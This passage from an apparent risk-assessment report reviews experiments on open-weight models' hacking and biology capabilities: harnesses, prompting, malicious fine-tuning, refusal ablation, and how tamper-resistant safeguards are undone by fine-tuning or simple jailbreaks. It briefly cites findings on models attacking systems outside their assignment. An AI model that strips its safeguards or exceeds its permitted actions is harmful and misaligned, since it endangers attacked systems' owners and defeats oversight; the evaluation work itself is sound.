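In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on whole networks. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on published accounts of real breaches. An attacking system had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network, and succeeded if it reached at least one valuable target in any attempt. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, in two harnesses. The model succeeded in 3 networks with an ordinary command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, and in 37 with Incalmo, the researchers' own harness.

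The logs from the command-line runs help explain the difference. Depending on the model and network, between 47 and 90 per cent of what the models tried had nothing to do with the goal, and they often got the commands wrong even when pursuing something relevant. In Incalmo, the model chooses among five kinds of step, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing low-level commands. Conventional programs then carry out the step using known methods. The harness also keeps a database of what the attacker has learned, so the model can look facts up instead of rereading pages of output.

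Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. Without the five high-level steps, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks. Without access to the database and a related planning service, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. When the researchers replaced all the conventional programs with copies of a language model, the system failed in all three networks they tried. Much of the hacking skill therefore came from the harness. But the model mattered too, because Caldera, an existing attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, had almost no success on the networks where the researchers tested it.

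This makes it hard to say how capable Sonnet 4 was. Someone who tested it only through a command line would have called it nearly useless for network attacks, but with about 8,000 lines of additional code it succeeded in almost every network. The 37 successes are also less impressive than they sound, because the networks had no defenders, the vulnerabilities were all publicly known, and the system captured every target in only 9 networks. The result also didn't extend to the open-weight models of the time. Singer and colleagues tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 in the older harnesses and found that these models couldn't follow the instructions or run commands correctly. Only closed models produced meaningful results.

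Newer open-weight models can make better use of a harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested two of them, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.AI and Google's much smaller Gemma-4-31B, alongside the closed models GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5. The models looked for security flaws in a program in real use that passes requests to language models. The flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not recall them from published reports. Each model worked with a short prompt, with a detailed prompt that described types of flaw and common false alarms, and with the detailed prompt plus a call graph, which is a map of which parts of a program use which others. This call graph also marked where outside data could enter. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

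| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the change from the short prompt to the version with the call graph, which helped the weaker models most in percentage terms. GLM-5.1, however, gained the most from the detailed prompt alone, and adding the call graph removed most of that gain. Only Gemma did better with the call graph than without it. Giving a model more information about a program can evidently distract it.

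GLM-5.1 found 38 per cent as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the short prompt and 83 per cent as many with the detailed prompt. A tester who used only the short prompt would have concluded that the open-weight model was far behind, but an attacker could have closed most of that gap by writing better instructions.

With the detailed prompt, the share of GLM-5.1's security reports that reviewers could not confirm also rose from 13 to 28 per cent, and the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. The prompt seems to have worked partly by making the model search for longer. Each condition had only two runs, and counts could shift by a third between runs, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. GLM-5.1's rise from 30.5 to 71.5 is probably too large to be chance.

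In May 2026, security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared five open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He used four versions of crackaddr, a well-known flaw in the mail program Sendmail: the original source code, a rewrite, a compiled program, and a compiled program scrambled to make analysis harder. He first ran every model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. All the open-weight models except GLM-5.1 did significantly worse than Opus. They were slower to write a small program that tests whether an input triggers the flaw, and quicker to resort to testing the code with random inputs.

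Iozzo then added a harness that organised the analysis into short rounds, and ran each test ten times. He reports that this closed most of the gap on the harder versions. A plausible explanation is that the harness supplied working habits that Opus already had.

GLM-5 trailed Opus, but GLM-5.1 matched it on all four versions. The two GLM models have the same base model but differ in their post-training, the further training a developer does after a model has learned from a large body of text. The tools were the same, so the difference in results must have come from the post-training. Anyone who holds the weights can continue that training, but Z.AI probably spent far more on it than most attackers could.

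Iozzo's comparison helps explain how the models work, but it covers only one flaw. Every model recognised the original version, which suggests they had all seen it in training. A model that matches Opus on crackaddr may still be much worse at searching a large program for an unknown flaw. The test may also slightly understate the open-weight models' ability, because they had to run in a tool built for their competitor.

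Companies that sell security services have reported similar effects. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) covers a flaw that lets website users reach other people's records by changing an identifier. On a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with only a prompt, Claude Code scored 32 per cent, and Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 per cent. Semgrep has an interest in showing that its system improves results, but the size of the difference fits the other results.

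Swapping one general-purpose harness for another may matter much less. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a known flaw in a software component endangers a project that uses it. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's Codex tool than in OpenCode, a rival tool, but used more than twice as many tokens per case. GPT-5.4 mini performed about equally well in both, although it used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex. The task is to classify a flaw that someone has already found, so it requires less of the harness than an open-ended search would.

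### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of complete harnesses was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems searched real open-source programs for flaws and repaired them, without human help, for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

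In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They found 86 per cent of the planted flaws, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. Both the language models and the systems around them improved during that year, so the contest can't show how much of the gain came from each. The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, though Zhang and colleagues put that number at 25.

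DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. A successful task could be finding a flaw, patching one or correctly judging someone else's bug report, so this figure is not the cost of finding a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws. Some of that money paid for several teams to find the same flaw. Only $82,000 went on language models, and the rest paid for ordinary computing.

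Much of that computing went to fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it breaks. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer on the contest's 63 flaws and found 34 without a language model. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that advantage. These 22 flaws are the better measure of what AI added. For 15 of them, the system had information on which recent code change to examine, which made the search much easier.

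Reliability affected the ranking more than ingenuity did. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through, while the winner kept scoring to the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, but the contest's activity records support their conclusion.

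The contest also showed that a harness can get good results from modest models. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities with 90 per cent accuracy. The system used only non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are probably more capable than those.

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems, and four did so on the day of the results. Trail of Bits has since released a version that an individual can run. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, when a follow-up prize scheme ended, the finalists had used such systems to find 83 vulnerabilities in widely used software outside the contest. Incalmo and the scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used are also public.

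A developer that publishes weights today should therefore assume that attackers already have a good harness, though they would still have work to do. The contest systems ran on large clusters of rented computers, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a barrier to wider use, and nearly all of them relied on closed models. Two teams trained open models for the contest, but only one used its model in the final. Five of the seven systems send their requests through software that works with many providers, so switching to an open-weight model should be fairly easy, although the contest did not test how well that would work. The systems also find crashes and write patches but don't build exploits, so publishing them helps attackers less than one might expect from the number of flaws found.

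### What a weak score with a simple harness shows

A poor score in a simple harness does not show that a model is safe to release. Sonnet 4 with a command line and GLM-5.1 with a short prompt both looked much weaker than they were. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) lists five things an attacker can adjust to get more out of a model, including the agent's workflow and the prompt, which the model itself can rewrite after each failure. Its experiments limited the attacker to eight hours on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent, to show how little money these adjustments take.

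A low score is still somewhat informative, because a harness can only help a model that can use it. Gemma-4-31B found fewer flaws in its best setup than GLM-5.1 did in its worst. A post on the blog of APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a successful search for unknown flaws with GLM-5.1. A small version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow, so the author had to use GLM-5.1 on Z.AI's computers instead of running a model locally.

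Small models may be becoming less limited, however. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B entirely on a laptop. With the right scaffolding, it produced about as many findings on two applications as much larger models did. The findings may not have been equally accurate or serious, and two applications are a small sample. But developers can't assume that a model small enough to run on a laptop is too weak to pose a misuse risk.

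Using the same harness for every model can favour whichever model the harness suits. *Skill-Use* (2026) compared models on about 170 general tasks in Claude Code and in Codex. The strongest models kept their order in both, but the ranking of mid-level open-weight models changed. Galea Curmi and Wilde mention that XBOW, a security company, had to rewrite its prompts to get the best performance from a new version of Claude Opus. If a new version of one company's model needs different prompts, an open-weight model from another company may well need them too. A published gap between open and closed models could therefore partly reflect how much effort the testers put into each.

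The harness can also change what a model tends to do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often its models attack systems outside their assignment. The measured rate could be more than 100 times lower with a finished product's harness and instructions than in a research test. A low rate in the finished product is therefore weak evidence of how a downloaded model will behave in someone else's harness.

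A developer can't test every possible harness, but it can test several good public ones and see how much the score changes. If a model does as badly in three strong harnesses as in a simple one, its own ability is probably the limit. If its score rises with each better harness, as GLM-5.1's did when it received better instructions, the developer should expect attackers to raise it further.

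## Experiments that fine-tune the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change the model itself as well as the tools around it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, can help an attacker by removing refusals, so that the model gives answers it could already produce, or by adding skills it lacked. Removing refusals takes few resources and works well. The evidence on adding skills conflicts. OpenAI used its best methods to train one of its open-weight models for hacking and barely improved it, while the Chinese company Z.AI reports that further training more than doubled a model's scores for building exploits.

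### Removing refusals

If a model still refuses harmful requests, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that it lacks the knowledge or only that it declined to answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe software that measures knowledge and refusal separately, before and after someone removes the safeguards. They tried it on Meta's Llama-3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion).

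They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also reads the probability the model assigns to each option, so it gets an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. To measure compliance, they wrote a separate set of openly harmful requests, 516 of them about cyberattacks, and had another language model judge whether each reply complied.

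Multiplying a model's accuracy by its compliance gives a rough measure of what Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is the difference in this product between the model with and without its safeguards.

Two methods removed the safeguards. One was fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other was refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly and needs no training. The "abliterated" models on Hugging Face are made with this kind of method.

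In the biology tests, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95 per cent. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Meta's safety training had evidently reduced compliance without removing the models' underlying knowledge.

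This explains why the gap widens with scale. Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 4 per cent of requests at first and 95 per cent afterwards. The smallest model's product rises from 0.02 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the largest model's rises from 0.03 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. A developer who tested only the original models would see two nearly identical low scores and could conclude that the largest was no more dangerous than the smallest. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

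The product is a crude measure, and it probably overstates what small models know. A model that guessed at random would answer a quarter of the questions correctly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, so the smallest Llama's 55 per cent may reflect very little knowledge. The true difference between small and large models could therefore be greater than the measured one. Dombrowski and colleagues add that a model might be less accurate on truly dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place, in which case the measure would overstate the danger.

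Fine-tuning the Llama models to remove refusals typically lowered the quality of their answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss, though Dombrowski and colleagues lacked the hardware to try it on the 405-billion-parameter model. Earlier research that they cite found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for its customers may unintentionally offer one that answers dangerous questions.

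Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their models and found no sign that any of the three had tested a model after removing its safeguards. A safety test run before an open release with the safeguards still in place provides little information about the model that attackers will use.

### OpenAI's simulated attacker

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect data on harmful tasks and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

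Wallace and colleagues trained mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They used the same software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have software as good, so in this respect the test was severe.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

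The biology version learned to use a web browser during tasks. Its training tasks included biology questions, web research and laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. The table compares its results on OpenAI's four biology tests with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models available at the time.

| What the test measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
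|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, such as what people in a field know but seldom write down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
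| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Lower | Clearly higher |

Fine-tuning substantially raised several biology scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing questions. On the long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model remained worse than human experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness.

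TroubleshootingBench is probably the most informative of the four tests for a model with a browser, because the model can't look up the answers. Scientists with doctorates wrote 52 procedures that they had carried out themselves and that aren't available online. They introduced a mistake into a step of each procedure and described the result, and the model had to identify the mistake. The original gpt-oss also beat the other open-weight models on this test, so its lead did not depend on the malicious fine-tuning.

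SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model had a terminal with standard penetration-testing software and a browser that blocked every site known to contain solutions. The researchers kept a set of professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges (four easy, one medium) for the final test.

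The fine-tuned model solved slightly more professional challenges than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. No model completed any of the ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a predecessor of o3 and having it choose the best of several next steps. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than four points, but the researchers estimate that letting the model retry each challenge hundreds of times would raise the score considerably.

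Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped in biology but did little for hacking. The original model never refused on the cyber tests. The model didn't try to use the browser in 74 per cent of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4 per cent. Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made mistakes in calling its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking puzzles didn't fix the remaining problems.

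Even o3 scored zero on the ranges, so the zero for gpt-oss cannot show whether fine-tuning brought it any closer to success. The results support only the narrower conclusion that neither model could carry out a multi-step attack on its own with those tools.

The study's other limitations bias its results in different directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, and mostly did not give them the same tools. This makes gpt-oss look better relative to those models than it was, which probably leads the study to overstate the marginal risk of releasing it.

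The study by Wallace and colleagues probably underestimates absolute risk. Its training data were small in scale and included no real zero-day vulnerabilities, and its harness was little more than a terminal and a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate harnesses have improved results elsewhere, as in the network experiments by Singer and colleagues. The study combined strong training with a weak harness, but an attacker with a million dollars would surely spend some of it on tools.

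The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level for both biology and cyber, and gpt-oss scored about the same or lower, so Wallace and colleagues inferred that gpt-oss was below High too. If testers had underestimated o3, for example by using simple tools, Wallace and colleagues would have underestimated gpt-oss in the same way.

### Models that gained from further training

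Other researchers have made open-weight models better at hacking with much less effort. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 658 past capture-the-flag challenges and automated their setup so that models could practise on them. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, solved 274 of the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller Qwen3 models on 486 records of these successful attempts.

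The same lead author earlier worked on *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which doesn't need working challenges. Language models simulate both the hacker and the system's responses, and the smaller models learn from the 9,464 resulting transcripts. The table gives the average share of challenges each model solved on a single attempt, across three benchmarks with 323 challenges in total.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
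|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest model trained with CTF-Dojo scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3-0324, one of the two models it had learned from, which averaged 30.3 per cent. Its scores rose almost in proportion to the number of training examples, so using more than 486 examples might raise them further. Training on real attempts produced nearly the same result as training on simulated ones, with about a twentieth as many records.

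The fine-tuned models' abilities were still modest. The 32-billion-parameter model gained the most on challenges written for high-school students, where its score rose from 65.9 to 83.5 per cent. On 40 professional challenges, it went from solving 2 (5.0 per cent) to solving 7 (17.5 per cent). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from early 2025, did better on average, at 39.0 per cent.

An attacker can sometimes improve a model without using a stronger one to train it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* describes fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion parameters on 33 of its own successful attempts at high-school cybersecurity challenges. The model then did better on 36 similar challenges that it had not trained on. But longer training on the same few examples made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts at a challenge helped less.

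With a small budget, the largest gain in these experiments came from letting the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, not from fine-tuning. For less than $36 of computing, this raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent from a baseline of 58 per cent, which implies a rate above 81 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the improved method, which allowed several attempts while the baseline allowed only one. It also assumes that the attacker can start again after a failure. A live system may lock the account or alert its owner, so an attacker who expects only one chance has more reason to fine-tune the model beforehand.

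Z.AI reports the most striking gain. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for a release announced in August 2026, states that the new model shares a base model with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.2 reportedly scored 77.2 per cent on CyberGym and 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Z.AI gave GLM-5.3's scores as 84.5 and 54.4 per cent.

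Z.AI calls GLM-5.3 the best model on CyberGym for vulnerability discovery, but that test's main task gives the model a description of the flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* makes the same objection and adds that manual checks confirmed only 9 zero-day vulnerabilities among the 759 crashes that CyberGym's creators collected. ExploitBench also tells the model about the flaw and gives credit for partial progress, so a score of 54.4 per cent doesn't mean the model fully exploited that share of the flaws.

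The 30-point jump on ExploitBench still matters because the test resembles attacking users who have not installed a published fix. The best closed models remained well ahead on this test. KrASIA reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent. In a separate timed test in which models built attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

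Accounts differ on whether Z.AI set out to produce these skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.AI's model card describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected as post-training grew. Both could be true if Z.AI included some hacking practice and the model became better at exploitation than planned. The difference matters to other developers because, if ordinary training in coding produces much of the skill, they can't prevent it just by leaving out hacking exercises.

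### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between OpenAI's result and CTF-Dojo probably comes from the models' different starting points. Zhuo and colleagues argue that open-weight models had fallen behind at hacking because they lacked training data on how to act over many steps. A model that doesn't know how to keep working in a terminal can learn a lot from a few hundred examples of another model doing so. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss the basics of working this way.

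A result from OpenAI's study supports this explanation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, a design close to CTF-Dojo's, and saw no improvement. If copying successful attempts helps the Qwen3 models but not gpt-oss, the method alone can't account for the difference. The tests were not identical, though, because OpenAI judged its model on professional challenges, while CTF-Dojo's biggest gains in points came from much easier ones.

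GLM-5.3 fits this account less well, because GLM-5.2 was already a capable coding model. The breadth of GLM-5.3's training may explain its cyber scores. Z.AI also reports a 50 per cent improvement on its own coding benchmark and much better performance on long tasks. Wallace and colleagues had found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it used time and tools poorly and tended to give up early. General training that corrects these habits should also make a model better at hacking, but an attacker with 264 puzzles would have trouble correcting them.

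Spending may also matter, because a company's main post-training effort can cost far more than the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues allowed their attacker. Training methods also improved in the year between the two results, so the same budget might now elicit more capability from gpt-oss than it did in 2025. The result of a fine-tuning test therefore becomes outdated as methods improve, as does the result of a test with a particular harness.

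Finally, the tests differ in what they can detect. ExploitBench credits partial progress, so it can register gains that a capture-the-flag challenge would miss. OpenAI's fine-tuning may have helped gpt-oss get further into tasks that it still failed. Z.AI's figures could instead overstate the gains, because they are all the company's own, and training a model on exercises that resemble a benchmark can raise its score by more than its general ability.

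On balance, it looks easy to improve a weak model at hacking and hard for an outsider to improve a strong one by much. This gives the developer of a strong model only limited reassurance, because an expensive training run has to happen only once if whoever pays for it publishes the result. Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so attackers can benefit from its post-training by downloading the weights. A developer that rules out harm because few attackers could afford the training is assuming that no company will do the training and release the result.

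### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Since removing refusals is so easy, researchers have looked for safeguards that further training can't undo. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented a way of training a model to withstand later fine-tuning. They reported that it was the first method to hold up under the rigorous attacks they considered.

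Later that year, Qi and colleagues contradicted this claim in work cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, finding that small changes in an attacker's training settings could remove safeguards of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues add that the method also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In their review of the research up to August 2025, they conclude that attackers can consistently undo such techniques within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands, so needing several hundred is usually not much of an obstacle.

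Some of these defences also fail without any fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that the designers assumed an attacker would need to teach the model harmful behaviour, although an ordinary model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge. They tried simpler, well-known ways of getting around refusals. On three sets of harmful requests, the success rate against protected models rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. A developer that tests a safeguard only against fine-tuning can therefore miss an easier way past it.

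To keep models from learning about biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues removed related text from the training data and then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. A less strict version passed some of the suspect documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

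The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On threat-related biology questions, they did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

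One of those other methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly made it ineffective, even though the text had nothing to do with biology. The same training did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues argue that methods applied after training tend to leave the knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring it back. If a model never learned the knowledge, further training has to teach it from the beginning.

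Teaching a filtered model dangerous knowledge requires good data, and O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a greater obstacle for attackers than computing power. The WMDP questions and texts, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require scarcer expertise. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training, and each of their attacks took only about 17 hours on two advanced processors. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could train the model for much longer, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering would withstand the kind of attacker that OpenAI imagined.

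A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, they could use it directly, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for single facts but less persuasive for a long project where the hard part is combining many documents and working out what went wrong. A capable model might help with that even if it had learned none of the facts beforehand.

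A partial filter may achieve very little. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biological text and roughly halved the data it took from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology scores. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in other respects. Still, halving a collection leaves plenty of text to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed far more.

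O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

Their success with filtering comes from small models that were not trained as assistants and were tested on multiple-choice questions. It is uncertain whether the result extends to a large model that reasons at length and uses tools. They also suspect that filtering works better for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

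Vulnerability discovery seems a poor candidate for filtering by this standard. It draws on ordinary programming, which appears in a large part of a model's training data and which developers want their models to learn. Moonshot AI says that removing cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on an internal test, but the skill may return as later training improves a model's general coding ability, as Z.AI says happened with GLM-5.3. Filtering also can't withhold a program's source code, which is the main thing a model needs to find a flaw in open-source software, because the attacker's harness supplies it.

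## Experiments that change context length, token budget and number of attempts

An attacker's harness can give a model a program's source code, but the model can read only part of a large program at once. What it finds also depends on how long it can work and how many attempts it gets.

Models often use only part of a long context window reliably and miss information in the rest. The token budget covers the whole task, so it can be hundreds of times larger than the context window. When a task doesn't fit in the window, the harness selects what to keep there as the work goes on.

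The harness in AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses compaction to let models work beyond their context windows. When the running text passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier part. The smallest window among the tested models was 200,000 tokens, and compaction lets such a model work through a budget of 100 million tokens, 500 times as much. But the model loses any detail the summary leaves out and has to look it up again.

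The model also uses up its token budget quickly, because it rereads its context before each step. If the context holds 100,000 tokens and the budget counts every rereading, 2.5 million tokens allow only about 25 steps.

### How much code fits in a window

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, equate 128,000 tokens with about 500,000 characters, or roughly four characters per token. If a line of code averages 40 characters, it takes about 10 tokens, and a window of one million tokens holds about 100,000 lines. The median project in CyberGym-E2E has 613,227 lines, which would be about 6.1 million tokens, or six such windows. Even if the lines were half as long, the project would fill about three windows.

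A harness can get around this by not loading the whole program. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a system that divides the search among several agents and gives each one only the code it needs for a narrow task. Its models had context windows of one million tokens, and the harness was set to compact the context at 800,000. Because each agent received only selected code, no experiment reached that point, not even the one on Wireshark, a network analysis program with 2.1 million lines of source code (about 21 million tokens by the same arithmetic).

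### Detection as the surrounding code grows

Many older studies of vulnerability detection used models that could read only a short piece of code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on the subject and found that eight had used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens or less. A substantial share of the vulnerable functions in common datasets are longer than that, so the model may never have seen the lines that contained the flaw.

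Models with larger context windows can still miss a flaw in a file that fills only a small part of the window. Sovrano and colleagues gave six models, three of them open-weight, 794 files with known flaws of three kinds common in websites. All the models were less likely to find a flaw if the file was larger or the flaw was further down in it. Three-quarters of the files were shorter than about 19,000 characters, which is less than 4 per cent of what GPT-4o's window could hold.

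A larger file also contains more wrong lines to choose from, which could explain part of the decline. The researchers therefore took five flaws of each kind and moved the faulty code to different positions in files of different sizes, producing more than 500 combinations for each kind. The models still tended to miss flaws near the end of large files. Splitting files into smaller pieces raised the share of flaws they found by more than 37 per cent on average. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact lengths at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models fail, but any attacker can easily reduce the problem by splitting the code.

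The decline doesn't appear at every scale. *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) found that models detected flaws more often in longer functions, and that the flaw's position in the function made no difference. Both results can be true because the extra lines of a long function usually bear on what it does, while much of a long file may have nothing to do with the flaw.

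Some flaws can't be found by looking at a single function. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, give an example from libgit2, a library for managing versions of code. One function reports success while returning an empty result, which would be harmless if the function that calls it checked for that, but it doesn't. A model needs to see both functions to know that there is a flaw.

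Lira and colleagues tested whether seeing neighbouring functions helps a model detect vulnerabilities, using 509 known vulnerabilities and four inexpensive closed models. Each model was given the flawed function alone, then with the functions it calls, then with the functions that call it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 74 to 54 per cent when it was also given the functions that the flawed one calls, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 88 to 77 per cent when it was given the callers.

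The test included only vulnerable functions, so a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100 per cent. Extra code may have made the GPT models worse at spotting flaws or less likely to call any function vulnerable, and the experiment can't show which. Haiku probably didn't score highly just by answering "vulnerable" often, because it also explained the flaw correctly in 93.6 per cent of the cases that the researchers checked by hand.

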